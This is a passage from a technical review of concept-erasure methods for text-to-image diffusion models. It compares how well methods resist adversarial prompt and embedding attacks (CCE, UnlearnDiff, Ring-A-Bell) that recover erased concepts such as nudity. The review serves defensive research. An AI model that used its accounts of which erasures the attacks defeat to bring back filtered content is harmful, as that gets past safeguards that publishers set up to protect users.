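| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 0.00 | 3.40 | 66.31 | 29.27 | 15.84 |
| STEREO | 1.05 | 2.10 | 4.21 | 4.21 | 30.23 | 15.70 |
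| BARRIER | 3.15 | 16.84 | 37.89 | 13.68 | 30.39 | 16.61 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO perform similarly well except against CCE. AdvUnlearn almost completely stops the two attacks that search for prompts, but CCE succeeds against it in 66.31% of cases, compared with 4.21% for STEREO. Like PARSE, STEREO trains against a search very similar to CCE, but it also resists the two prompt attacks.

CCE succeeds against BARRIER 13.68% of the time, far less often than against RECE (46.31%), which has the next best result without a gradient-based adversarial loop. However, CCE searches a larger space than UnlearnDiff, so it should succeed at least as often. UnlearnDiff succeeds against BARRIER 37.89% of the time. CCE's search probably gets stuck on this model, and a better search might succeed considerably more often.

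Small differences in the table mean little because the test probably used only 95 prompts, as most of the percentages are multiples of 1/95. STEREO's 4.21% would then be four images and BARRIER's 13.68% thirteen. ESD and UCE also have identical FID and CLIP scores, which is unlikely for two such different edits and is probably a copying error. Another table in the same paper lists UCE with an FID of 14.07 and a CLIP score of 30.85.

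Attack success rates also vary widely between papers, even for the same attack on the same method. The next table gives UnlearnDiff's success rate for nudity in three papers.

| Method | Miksa and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 43.2 | 80.0 | 73.2 |
| RECE | 53.1 | 65.5 | 72.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.4 | 21.1 | 64.8 (U-Net) |
| STEREO | 4.2 | 31.0 | 14.1 |

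STEREO's figure varies by a factor of seven across the three papers, which use different prompts and detection rules. Some also copy results from earlier work. In all three, AdvUnlearn and STEREO resist this attack better than ESD and RECE, but the papers differ on which of the two is better. S-GRACE's 12.7% and AEGIS's 8.5% come from different set-ups, so they don't show which method is stronger.

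BARRIER works by controlling how far a layer's output can move. Its training data consist of 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person" and 800 of people wearing clothes, all generated by the original model. Miksa and colleagues record the layer's inputs, or activations, for the nude images and find the few directions in which these vary most. If $\mu$ is the average activation, $z_f$ the position along those directions and $z_r$ the position along all others, then changing the layer's weights by $\Delta W$ and its bias by $\Delta b$ changes the output by

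$$(\Delta W\mu+\Delta b)+\Delta W_f z_f+\Delta W_r z_r ,$$

where $\Delta W_f$ and $\Delta W_r$ are the parts of $\Delta W$ that act on the two sets of directions. The first term shifts every image alike and the third affects directions that don't distinguish one nude image from another. BARRIER penalises both. The middle term is where the erasure should happen.

Along each main direction, BARRIER marks the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the nude activations. These ranges form a box in which the layer may change freely. Next to it are two protected boxes, one with lower values in every direction and one with higher values. Interval arithmetic gives the smallest and largest change anywhere in a protected box directly from its corners, and the loss penalises both. This penalty limits the change throughout a region, whereas UCE's retain set holds the output at chosen points. An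 erasure loss borrowed from SalUn trains the model to respond to the nude prompt as it does to the clothed one.

Protecting the ranges on either side of the nude activations also restricts the erasure, because a linear layer can't change its output more in the middle than at the edges. Suppose that, along one direction, the nude activations run from −1 to 1, the upper protected range runs from 1 to 3, and training changes the layer's weight by 0.2. The output then changes by 0.2 to 0.6 in the protected range, but by at most 0.2 where the erasure should happen. Miksa and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and use the penalty's weight to balance protection and erasure.

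In practice, BARRIER favours erasure over preservation. On the I2P prompts, it reduced NudeNet's detections from 743 to 17, compared with 66 for RECE. Its FID of 16.61 was the highest, and therefore worst, in the comparison, although its CLIP score was slightly better than STEREO's. On FLUX.1-dev, detections fell from 605 to 171 while FID rose from 21.3 to 31.1. Miksa and colleagues argue that FID registers any shift in overall appearance, and that the images still match their captions.

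The mathematical guarantee limits how much a protected layer's output can change. It doesn't guarantee that the concept has been erased, and Miksa and colleagues say only tests can show whether it is gone.

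## Deciding when to stop

Most erasure loops end after a fixed number of rounds. Dark Miner tests an image in every round, and PARSE tests the direction of the latest residual embedding. All three rules can end a loop while the model can still generate the target concept.

### Fixed counts

Gong and colleagues chose RECE's number of rounds for nudity through a small experiment. They ran the loop for five rounds, numbered 0 to 4, and before each erasure they generated one image from the residual embedding the search had just found. The images from rounds 0, 1 and 2 showed nudity and those from rounds 3 and 4 did not, so the team kept the model as it stood after round 2, the third round. They argue that erasing the later embeddings would only have damaged the model's ordinary images.

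One image per round is weak evidence, because if the embedding from round 3 produced nudity half the time, a single image would still look clean half the time. The length penalty in RECE's search also makes a clean image harder to interpret. In the two-dimensional example given earlier, the penalised vector shrank from 0.84 to 0.11 in one round. A clean image in round 3 may therefore mean only that the embedding is too short to produce nudity, while a longer one in the same direction still could. An image from the unpenalised embedding would help to show whether the concept is gone or the embedding is just too short.

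For objects, Gong and colleagues chose one round after comparing accuracy on the erased class with accuracy on the other classes, so they also took damage into account. They set the length penalty separately for each class. It was 0.001 for churches and garbage trucks, which UCE had struggled to erase, and 0.1 for English springers, golf balls and parachutes. The published results use the same accuracy measures as the tuning, so they probably overstate how well the method works a little. Someone erasing a new concept would have to repeat this tuning.

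STEREO runs a preset number of search-and-erase rounds, $K$. Too many rounds do less direct harm here than in RECE, because STEREO discards the models that it damages while searching. However, the formula that Srivatsan and colleagues give for the final erasure averages the push away from the target over the embeddings found, so each one has a weight of $1/K$. If the later rounds return embeddings that no longer represent the target, they reduce the weight of the useful ones.

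AdvUnlearn trains for 1,000 iterations for every target, with 30 attack steps per iteration. At 78.6 seconds per iteration, this takes about 22 hours on one RTX A6000 graphics card. Zhang and colleagues also tried one attack step per iteration, which cut training to 3.4 hours. UnlearnDiff's success rate for nudity was then 28.9%, compared with 21.1% with 30 steps.

Training for 1,000 iterations on every concept erases some concepts more completely than others. After training, the UnlearnDiff attack succeeded in 2% of cases for Van Gogh, 14% for parachutes and 21% for nudity, while the CCE attack succeeded in 28%, 48% and 39%. With a fixed count, concepts that are harder to erase get no extra iterations.

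### Dark Miner's image test

After each search, Dark Miner generates one image $x_c$ from the mined embedding and one neutral image $x_r$ from the prompt "a photo". It compares them with the $k=3$ example images $x_e$ that it used in the search. With $E$ for CLIP's image encoder, the score is

$$s(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_e}\cos\big(E(x_c)-E(x_r),\;E(x_e)-E(x_r)\big).$$

Each difference is a direction in CLIP's space from the neutral image to another image. If the new image differs from the neutral one in the same way as the target images do, the score is close to 1. The loop continues while the score is above a threshold $\tau$, normally 0.2.

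An image unrelated to the target can score above zero. If the new image, the neutral picture and the target images are equally far apart in CLIP's space, they form an equilateral triangle, and the score is the cosine of its 60-degree angle, 0.5. If the new image is as far from the target images as the neutral picture is, it scores 0.2 only if its distance from the neutral picture is 0.4 times its distance from the target images. A harmless picture that looks unlike the neutral one could therefore keep the loop running after the concept has gone. Dark Miner probably limits this problem by training every mined embedding to behave like "a photo", the same prompt that produces the neutral picture.

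Meng and colleagues tested the score on the unedited model, with 100 images from "a photo" and 100 from "a photo of" each target. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a case with the target scores higher than one without it. It was 0.990 for nudity, 0.989 for churches, 1.000 for French horns, 0.997 for Van Gogh's style and 0.960 for the crayon style. These are easy cases, because an unedited model draws its subjects clearly. Towards the end of a loop, the test has to judge half-erased figures. The AUC also gives no guidance on where to put the threshold, which Meng and colleagues examined separately for nudity:

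| Threshold | Rounds | Training time (hours) | Images with nudity (%) | Ring-A-Bell success (%) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15 | 18.5 | 23.5 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 24.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.8 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 59.3 | 12.1 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 28 rounds and 34.5 hours. This nearly halves the nudity from ordinary prompts but makes no difference for Ring-A-Bell prompts, so the best threshold depends on which kind of prompt the publisher is worried about. The share of images with nudity was still falling at 0.2, the lowest threshold compared.

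Meng and colleagues also removed the test and set the number of rounds by hand. The model produced more nudity when they ran too few rounds. Running too many hardly changed the amount of nudity but damaged the model's other images, because the search was no longer finding embeddings that represented nudity. The test therefore prevents some of this damage.

Because each check relies on one image, the loop can also stop too early by chance. If every check had a 2% chance of wrongly scoring below the threshold, the loop would have only a 38% chance of getting through 48 checks without stopping early. Requiring two or three consecutive scores below the threshold would make an early stop much less likely, but would add a few searches.

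The test succeeded most clearly on PixArt-α, another image model, which produced nudity in only 1.2% of images before any editing. Dark Miner stopped at the first check and left the model unchanged, whereas a fixed count of 48 would have meant days of needless retraining. The CCE attack succeeded against PixArt-α in only 1.1% of cases, which supports the decision to stop. However, Dark Miner's loop and CCE both learn from example images, and if PixArt-α itself supplied them, few would have shown nudity.

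### PARSE's geometric test

PARSE checks whether to expand the erased space without using images. It converts the latest residual embedding to a value vector, scales it to length 1, and expands the erased space only if the part of the vector outside the erased and retained spaces is longer than $\eta=0.6$. This length is the sine of the angle between the vector and the combined erased and retained space, so PARSE does not expand the erased space if the angle is less than about 37 degrees.

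The exact threshold has little effect in practice. Saha and colleagues tried 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to angles of 24, 37 and 53 degrees. For nudity, CCE's success rate was 3.52%, 3.41% and 3.44% respectively, and UnlearnDiff's was 5.54%, 5.41% and 5.46%. This may be because the length drops abruptly from above 0.8 to below 0.4, so all three thresholds lead to the same decisions.

The test measures whether a direction is new, not whether the embedding still produces the target. PARSE can therefore add a new direction that has little to do with nudity, or stop at an embedding in the retained space that still produces nudity. Generating a few images from each residual embedding would expose both errors.

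Saha and colleagues describe two slightly different stopping rules. In their experiments, the loop stops at the first embedding below the threshold, while in their pseudocode it only skips that embedding and searches again, up to the fifth round. The second version is safer because another run of textual inversion may find something the first one missed.

### Choosing the strength of a single edit

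The same problem arises when a method makes one edit of adjustable strength. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first train the U-Net to draw the target more readily, using 30 images of it with an empty caption. The resulting change in the weights is called a task vector. With $\theta^*$ for the original weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the weights after this training, the edit subtracts the task vector:

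$$\theta=\theta^*-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta^*).$$

A larger $\alpha$ removes the target more thoroughly but damages everything else more. The edit doesn't depend on any prompt, so only the choice of $\alpha$ requires a search.

For this search, Pham and colleagues learn 100 embeddings that make the original model draw the target. Plain textual inversion gave embeddings whose similarity to the target's name clustered around zero. They therefore spread the 100 evenly over five bands of similarity to the name and prevented those within a band from being too alike. The edited model then generates one image from each embedding and one from the name. The erasure score is the highest CLIP similarity between any of these images and the name:

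$$\text{ES}(\alpha)=\max_{i}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\text{image}_i(\alpha),\ \text{name}\big).$$

In a test with Van Gogh's style, Pham and colleagues raised $\alpha$ until the score fell below 0.24. The score is a maximum, so a single embedding that still works keeps it high.

The score also depends on how many embeddings go into it. With fewer than five, a weak edit met the 0.24 limit even though CCE could still recover the style. Smaller sets are more likely to miss what remains of the style. If each embedding has an independent 10% chance of revealing it, a set of five misses it 59% of the time, while a set of 100 misses it about three times in 100,000.

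The embeddings come from the original model, but an attacker would search the edited one. Pham and colleagues justify this by arguing that adversarial prompts often transfer between original and edited models. STEREO and PARSE search again after each edit, which is slower but closer to what an attacker would do.

### Why a failed search does not prove absence

When a search finds nothing, the concept may be gone, or the search may have got stuck or looked in the wrong place. After Pham and colleagues erased French horns with a task vector, a prompt that named the instrument still produced one in 26.1% of images, while CCE's success rate was zero. Averaged over ten object classes, the name brought the object back 10.8% of the time and CCE 0.2%. The most effective embedding would do at least as well as the name, so CCE had not found it. A loop that relied on CCE to decide when to stop would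 have stopped while the name still produced French horns.

Trying every possible input would show whether a concept has been erased, but this is feasible only for tiny models. Pham and colleagues built one that draws handwritten digits from an embedding of eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 by training the model to draw other digits in its place. When asked for a 0, the model then drew one in only 1.4% of images. They next tried every embedding on a grid with five evenly spaced values in each dimension, or $5^8 = 390{,}625$ embeddings, and found some that produced a 0 with very high probability. The task-vector edit was much more robust on the same grid.

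With $L=6$ the grid already has 1.68 million points. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding of a single token has 768 numbers, so even two values per dimension would give more than $10^{231}$ combinations. Testing a grid also gives no information about the points between its values.

### What a clean sample shows

A sample of images can at least put a limit on how often the target appears. Let $p$ be the rate at which a given set of prompts produces it. The chance that $n$ independent images are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

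$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 300 images shows the target, its rate is therefore at most about 1%, assuming a perfect detector. If the detector finds only a share $q$ of the real cases, the bound for $n$ images rises to about $3/(qn)$. Missing a fifth of the cases would raise the bound for 300 images to about 1.25%. For a single clean image, the exact bound is 95%, so the one-image checks in RECE and Dark Miner rule out very little, even for the embedding they test.

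The bound also applies only to the prompts in the sample. In Gong and colleagues' tests, UCE alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero on five object classes. With 500 images per class, the classifier's recognition rate is below about 0.6% for the prompts they used. Pham and colleagues also tested UCE on these classes with 500 images, then attacked it with CCE. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

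| Class | Unedited model | UCE, object named in the prompt | UCE, under CCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Chain saw | 68.6 | 0.0 | 43.6 |
| French horn | 99.3 | 0.4 | 99.4 |
| Gas pump | 76.6 | 0.0 | 73.0 |
| Tench | 79.6 | 0.0 | 20.6 |

After erasure, the edited model again drew French horns and gas pumps almost as often as the unedited model did. The sample had been large enough but covered the wrong inputs.

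Repeating prompts creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the 300 images come from 30 prompts with ten images each. If some prompts reliably produce the target and the rest never do, the ten images from one prompt count as one observation. The upper bound on the share of dangerous prompts is then 9.5%. The publisher would learn more from additional prompts with one image each than from extra images of the same prompts.

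A loop that repeats the test after every round has more chances to pass by luck. If the target concept continues to appear in 1% of the model's images, a check of 300 images will miss it about 5% of the time. The loop then has about a 40% chance of stopping by luck within ten rounds. Testing a fresh sample after the loop has ended avoids this bias.

False alarms, by contrast, can keep the loop running after the concept is gone, which damages the model. If the rule demands zero detections in 300 images and the detector wrongly flags one clean image in a hundred, a perfectly erased model would pass only 5% of the time. It makes more sense to compare the count with the number of detections on images known to be harmless, or to have a person look at the last few flagged images.

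### Using one detector to stop and to grade

Meng and colleagues replaced CLIP with NudeNet in Dark Miner's check for nudity, and the loop stopped at the same round. This suggests that CLIP is good enough for this check. But they also used NudeNet to evaluate the finished model, so in that version they relied on the same detector both to stop the loop and to measure the result.

If the detector misses an image, that image passes both checks, so a second detector would help. If each detector independently missed a fifth of nude images, only 4% would get past both detectors. Real detectors probably miss more of the same images than that, so the gain would be smaller.

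Dark Miner's results for Van Gogh's style, where CLIP served both purposes, may show this. CLIP ranked Van Gogh as the most likely style in only 4.4% of the images, the lowest of any method compared. Yet the average probability that CLIP gave to Van Gogh was 12.6%, compared with 4.2% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 7.8% for SalUn. Many of Dark Miner's images may therefore still look somewhat like a Van Gogh, but not enough for CLIP to rank that style first. A human judge or an unrelated style classifier could check this.

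### A limit on damage

A loop can also stop when it has done too much harm to other images. This harm is easier to measure than the target's absence because the publisher can choose ordinary prompts in advance and run the same ones after every round, without having to find hidden traces of the target.

A rule that allowed Dark Miner's CLIP score to fall by at most one point, from 31.5 to 30.5, would have ended the loop somewhere between 20 and 48 rounds, with 12% to 21% of images still containing nudity. When RECE erased garbage trucks, its extra round lowered accuracy in other classes by 13.3 points. A five-point limit would have rejected that round and kept UCE's result, in which garbage trucks were still recognisable in 14.8% of images. So a damage limit protects the rest of the model but can leave much of the target in place. If the loop reaches that limit before it passes the test for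 the target, the publisher knows that the erasure is incomplete and has to decide whether to release the model anyway.

The reliability of the limit also depends on the prompts used to set it. Pham and colleagues measured damage as the average CLIP similarity for six concepts: two artists' styles, two objects and two actors. They plotted this average against the erasure score for different values of $\alpha$ and chose a value that balanced the two. The average could stay high even if the model lost a concept outside those six.

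Another option is to combine erasure and damage in one number and keep the round with the best result. Saha and colleagues propose such a score for comparing methods, called BEUS. With $A$ for the attack success rate in percent, it is the harmonic mean of

$$1-\frac{A}{100}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+\ln(1+\text{FID})}.$$

The harmonic mean is low when either part is low, so a model that resists every attack but produces poor images still gets a poor score. The formula also sets how much loss of image quality a gain in robustness can offset. For a model with an attack success rate of 10% and an FID of 14.2, cutting the success rate to zero would offset a rise in FID to 16.0. That trade might be worth making for sexual images, but would be harder to justify for a cartoon character.

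## What belongs to the concept: synonyms, variants and context

Suppose a publisher wants an image model to stop drawing Mickey Mouse. Users can ask for him by name, by a description such as "Disney's iconic mascot", or by his appearance, as a cartoon mouse with round black ears, red shorts and white gloves. An edit aimed at the words "Mickey Mouse" directly covers only the first kind of prompt. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) points out that such characters behave more like general concepts than like memorised text, because they appear in the training data in many poses, sizes and variations.

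How much the other prompts matter depends on the target. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) tested 15 fictional characters on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a vision-language model judging each image. The name produced the character in 88% of images, while descriptions did so in only 30% to 37%. For celebrities, the figures were 91% and about 18%. For everyday objects, the other terms are often subtypes, like "mare" for a horse, and they worked at least as well as the name. A low score on descriptions after an edit is therefore hard to interpret without the score from before the edit.

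### Asking a language model for the members

CRCE uses ChatGPT-o1 to list the terms that belong to a concept. For each target, the model generates 15 terms that refer to the same thing and 15 for closely related things that should not be erased. For Mickey Mouse, the first list could include "the first mouse character by Walt Disney", while Bugs Bunny belongs on the second. The model also rates its certainty about each term on a five-step scale, which Xue and colleagues convert to weights from 1.0 down to 0.2.

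Training adds both lists to ESD. With $a(c)$ for the noise prediction that ESD uses as its anchor, and $w$ for the weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ESD}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'}w_{c'}\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c',t)-a(c)\|^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}w_r\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,r,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,r,t)\|^2 .$$

The first sum gives every other term $c'$ the same anchor as the name. The second keeps the terms $r$ from the other list unchanged. Each step draws $M=5$ terms to erase and $N=3$ to keep. Xue and colleagues trained on ten terms from each list and saved five for testing. The table gives the percentage of images in which the judge found what the prompt asked for.

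| | Objects: name | Objects: new terms to erase | Objects: new terms to keep | Characters: name | Characters: new terms to erase | Characters: new terms to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83.3 | 91.6 | 80.6 | 88.3 | 30.1 | 86.8 |
| ESD-x | 3.3 | 39.9 | 69.9 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 71.2 |
| CRCE | 1.3 | 26.3 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 80.3 |

For characters, using the list of descriptions blocked new descriptions only slightly better than plain ESD-x did, but it preserved other characters better. The list helped more with celebrities, where new descriptions still produced the erased celebrity in 1.3% of images, compared with 10.8% for ESD-x.

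The gain on objects is probably smaller than it looks. CRCE's figure was 12.8% on the terms used in training and 26.3% on the test terms, so it didn't generalise fully. Xue and colleagues also chose $M$ and $N$ by comparing 16 combinations on the test terms, and 26.3% was the best result. The other combinations with unequal numbers gave 31% to 38%, and those with equal numbers gave 48% to 56%. They attribute the bad results to interference among too many terms, but that can't fully explain them, because one term of each kind did as badly as ten of each.

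The lists contain mistakes too. One of the training terms for Tom Cruise is "box-office megastar", which fits dozens of actors. When Xue and colleagues erased the Joker, the term "Gotham City antagonist" also erased Batman, because the image model strongly associates Gotham City with him. The same language model wrote the training and test terms, so any way of asking for a character that it didn't generate is missing from both.

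### Drawing a region around the word

Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *RealEra*, avoid lists. They noticed that a model that had supposedly forgotten Tom Cruise still drew him for "A still of Mission Impossible", and that "Antonov An-225 Mriya" brought back airplanes. Their method assumes that such phrases lie near the target in embedding space, and samples that space at random. With $e$ for the target's embedding and $v$ for a random vector, each sample is

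$$e+r\,\frac{v-e}{\|v-e\|},$$

where $r$ is a random distance up to a fixed limit. RealEra keeps the sample if its cosine similarity to $e$ falls between two thresholds, then sends it to a point near the anchor. (Sending every sample to exactly the same anchor damaged the model's other images.) It also draws samples from further out and trains the model to leave those unchanged. The edit uses the UCE formula first and LoRA training afterwards.

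Distance in CLIP's space doesn't match closeness in meaning. Xue and colleagues measured how far various terms lie from "dog" and found "puppy" and "cat" equally far away, at 0.419. A sphere around "dog" wide enough to hold all 15 of their dog terms, the farthest being "hound" at 0.570, also includes "cat", "pig", "wolf", "fox", "dingo" and "goat". Shrinking the sphere until it excludes "cat" leaves "pet dog", "pooch" and "family dog".

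Another weakness of random sampling is that few samples will move far towards "Mission Impossible". In a space with 768 dimensions, a random step of length $r$ typically moves only about $r/\sqrt{768}$, or 4% of its length, in any given direction.

Xue and colleagues had no access to RealEra's code, so they rebuilt its sampling on top of ESD-x. The rebuilt version still drew the named object in 48.9% of images and responded to 72.6% of the new terms, far worse than ESD-x alone. It leaves out the UCE step, so this isn't a fair test of the published method. But when they combined the same random samples with CRCE's loss, the figures were still 26.7% and 62.4%, so the sampling is probably at least part of the cause.

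Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, replace random samples with a directed search. They start from a prompt such as "An artwork by Van Gogh", keep the name fixed and adjust the embeddings of the words around it. Let $p$ be the original prompt, $q$ the adjusted one, $T$ the original text encoder and $T_\theta$ the encoder under training. The search uses two similarities,

$$H_1=\mathrm{sim}\big(T(p),T_\theta(q)\big),\qquad H_2=\mathrm{sim}\big(T(p),T(q)\big),$$

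and minimises $-H_1+H_2/H_1$. A high $H_1$ means that the edited encoder still turns $q$ into something the image network will draw as a Van Gogh. A low $H_2$ means that the original encoder placed $q$ far from the starting prompt. The search therefore moves outwards from the name for as long as the concept still comes through. After 30 steps, SAGE trains the text encoder against $q$ with the ESD loss and searches again.

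The search never runs the image network, so it finds an adversarial prompt in 0.93 seconds, compared with 57.75 seconds for AdvUnlearn. Full training takes 2.4 hours instead of 16.3.

On the I2P prompts, SAGE cut exposed body parts from 303 to 6, compared with 21 for RECE and 4 for AdvUnlearn. The Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded in 2.8% of cases against SAGE, 12.0% against RECE and 6.3% against AdvUnlearn. Using only half of SAGE's search objective raised the attack's success rate to 31.0% with $H_2$ alone and 7.0% with $H_1$ alone. After SAGE erased Van Gogh's style, a style classifier still placed him among its top three guesses for 8% of images, compared with 78% for UCE and 44% for RECE. SAGE preserved other painters' styles about as well as those two methods did.

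The I2P result shows that the search covers more than prompts containing the word, but Ring-A-Bell is a fairly weak attack. SAGE edits only the text encoder, as do AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE, which remain vulnerable to CCE.

### Varying the sentence around the word

The text encoder also gives a name a slightly different embedding in different sentences. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026; a different Pham from the one behind task vectors) added noise to the embedding of "a photo of Church" in an unedited model. A classifier had "church" among its top five guesses for 91% of the images at a noise ratio of 0.3, and for 4% at 0.8. The concept occupies a region of the embedding space, and training on one fixed prompt covers a single point in it.

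The obvious remedy is to train on many sentences, but that has a cost. If the model learns to treat "Mickey Mouse waving on a beach" like an empty prompt, it also learns to suppress waving and beaches. Pham and colleagues' method, Diversified Unlearning, therefore puts the same context on both sides. With $s$ for the context, $c$ for the target and $c^*$ for the anchor, it minimises

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,s+c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,s+c^*,t)\|^2 .$$

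The two prompts differ only in the target, so the loss does not train the model to change the beach. GPT-4o or GPT-5 writes the contexts, and a recognition model checks that each training prompt produces the target. The comparison below is for erasing five objects at once.

| Method | Erasure success (%) | Other objects preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 89.1 | 47.0 |
| ESD, varied prompts without pairing | 98.7 | 35.0 |
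| ESD, paired contexts | 95.4 | 73.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100.0 | 45.9 |
| AdvUnlearn, paired contexts | 98.8 | 73.2 |

Varying the prompts without pairing them increases erasure. Varied prompts that are paired erase a few points less but preserve about twice as much.

Pham and colleagues used Mario as their cartoon character, and a vision-language model scored how much the images resembled him, from 0 to 100. Paired contexts lowered the score from 16.3 to 13.5 for ESD and from 12.7 to 8.6 for AP, a method that searches for concepts to preserve, but raised it from 21.8 to 26.6 for UCE. With paired contexts, the AP model also generated Mario less from prompts that evoke him without naming him.

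UCE needs a different version of the method because it works on embeddings and has no images to anchor it. This version blends the target's tokens with those of related terms, such as "a man" for an actor, and adds those terms to the retain set. The chosen blend is 99.9% target, and heavier blending hurt preservation. A 0.1% change can hardly matter, so any benefit probably comes from the longer retain set.

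Adding detail to the contexts helps only up to a point. In a test of erasing the actor Henry Cavill with four levels of prompt complexity, the third level gave the best balance, and the most elaborate prompts made erasure worse.

### Adding pictures

Some members of a concept are hard to put into words. In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found prompts in which the words "rhodesian" and "birth" triggered nudity, although a thesaurus would not list "rhodesian" as a related word. They first tested erasure with words alone by running ESD on longer and longer lists. The ten-word list was nudity, sex, hentai, porn, unclothed, salacious, erotic, lewd, sensual and obscene. Their method, Co-Erasing, adds pictures to the single word "nudity".

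| Erased with | Nudity, I2P prompts (%) | Nudity, UnlearnDiff (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 20.4 | 76.1 | 17.29 | 0.302 |
| 4 words | 11.0 | 58.5 | 17.22 | 0.304 |
| 7 words | 4.2 | 38.1 | 17.52 | 0.298 |
| 10 words | 3.4 | 29.7 | 17.83 | 0.296 |
| 1 word and 200 images | 0.9 | 17.0 | 18.77 | 0.302 |

Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of adding words soon levels off. The table doesn't really support this, because the last three words still cut UnlearnDiff's success by more than eight points, with little loss of image quality. Someone without the means to train on images could erase a concept fairly well with a longer list of words.

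Even so, using images works better. The original model generates them from the prompt "a photo of nudity", and an image encoder turns each one into four vectors that enter the U-Net through a second cross-attention layer. The ESD loss then steers the model away from the word and the image together. The second layer is present only during training, so the finished model has its usual structure.

A picture of a church also contains trees and sky. To keep these out of the erasure, Co-Erasing first compares the picture with the word "church", which picks out the cross and the Gothic windows. Without this step, FID for nudity rose to 22.98 and the UnlearnDiff attack succeeded in 32.6% of cases. The published formula takes both the keys and the values of this comparison from the word's encoding, so, read literally, it produces a blend of the word's text vectors in proportions set by the picture.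 The pictures still matter, because replacing them with real pornographic photographs doubled UnlearnDiff's success rate to 33.9%. Li, Xu and colleagues think the model's own images work better because they match what the model has learned.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, combine pictures with a language model's list. For their method, TICoE, GPT-5 expands "church" into phrases such as "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower". Each training step uses a random weighted average of their embeddings $e_i$:

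$$e_c=\sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1 .$$

The average always lies between phrases on the list, so it can't drift into unrelated concepts as RealEra's random steps can, but it also can't reach forms of the concept outside the list. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter set to $1/\tau$. According to the paper, a high $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal, but with this formula it would concentrate them on a few phrases, so anyone reproducing TICoE would need to check which was meant.

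The method uses the pictures at three sizes, and a small transformer trained alongside the U-Net combines them. When the target was "gun", UnlearnDiff succeeded in 2% of cases, compared with 10% against Co-Erasing and 20% against ESD. Its success rate was 38% without the list and 16% without the pictures at several sizes. The list's length had an erratic effect, with rates of 26% for ten phrases, 12% for twenty and 22% for fifty. All of these rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test prompts, so the difference between 12% and 2% may be only five images.

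Using pictures to define a concept also brings in objects that look similar. After Co-Erasing removed guns, the model drew a recognisable camera 40% of the time, down from 93%. With TICoE, the figure was 92%.

### What a biased search leaves behind

All of these methods use a model to determine what the target concept includes, and the result can be skewed. Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from the prompt "nudity" with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted 89 exposed female body parts and 1 exposed male body part.

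RECE's search starts from that word, so it has the same imbalance. The table gives the detections on the I2P prompts, excluding feet, bellies, armpits and buttocks.

| | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 204 | 56 |
| After UCE | 37 | 27 |
| After RECE | 8 | 10 |

RECE removed 96% of the female detections and 82% of the male ones. Most of the male detections are bare chests, which may not worry everyone, but four of the remaining ten are genitals, down from ten in the unedited model. More rounds of the same search probably wouldn't fix this, because every round has the same mostly female target. Running the loop separately on "nude man" and "nude woman" would be easy to try.

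The same pattern appears with other ways of finding members. After SAGE, detections of female breasts fell from 267 to 1, while detections of male genitals fell only from 7 to 4 and made up most of what was left. In Pham and colleagues' test of AP with paired contexts, female breasts fell from 266 to 49 and male genitals rose from 7 to 15. The male counts are small and don't always rise, but the gap between female and male results is consistent enough to take seriously. Varying the sentence around "nudity" evidently doesn't change which people the model generates.

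Image pools have this problem too, as with Dark Miner. Co-Erasing's 200 pictures come from the prompt "a photo of nudity", which is almost the same as the one Gong and colleagues used. Looking through the pool for a few minutes before training would reveal the imbalance. For Mickey Mouse, one would check whether the pool includes the black-and-white Mickey of the 1920s.

### Who decides the disputed cases

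People disagree about whether some images belong to a concept. Those who want nudity removed, for example, may disagree about life drawings, marble statues and photographs in a guide to breast examination. Erasure determines whether the model can still generate such images, usually without anyone having discussed whether it should.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate unsafe output with several prompts, one of which asks for a study of a woman in the forest by Herbert James Draper, who died in 1920 and often painted mythological nudes. They count a nude in response as a failure, as would a company running a children's app, but an art school probably wouldn't.

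A detector labels images consistently but does not take their purpose into account. NudeNet reports an exposed breast whether the picture is pornography or a medical illustration. What counts as nudity also depends on which categories researchers choose. Gong and colleagues include shirtless men in their total, while Zhu and colleagues do not.

A language model captures more of how people use words, and it can distinguish a medical illustration from pornography when prompted. By default, it tends to include too much in a concept. Li, Xu and colleagues used one to write a set of expressions related to nudity, then found which were closest to their generated images. The top matches included "fine art nude", "high-art nudity" and "body as sculpture". Training against those images therefore probably pushes the image model away from art nudes too, although nobody chose them as a target.

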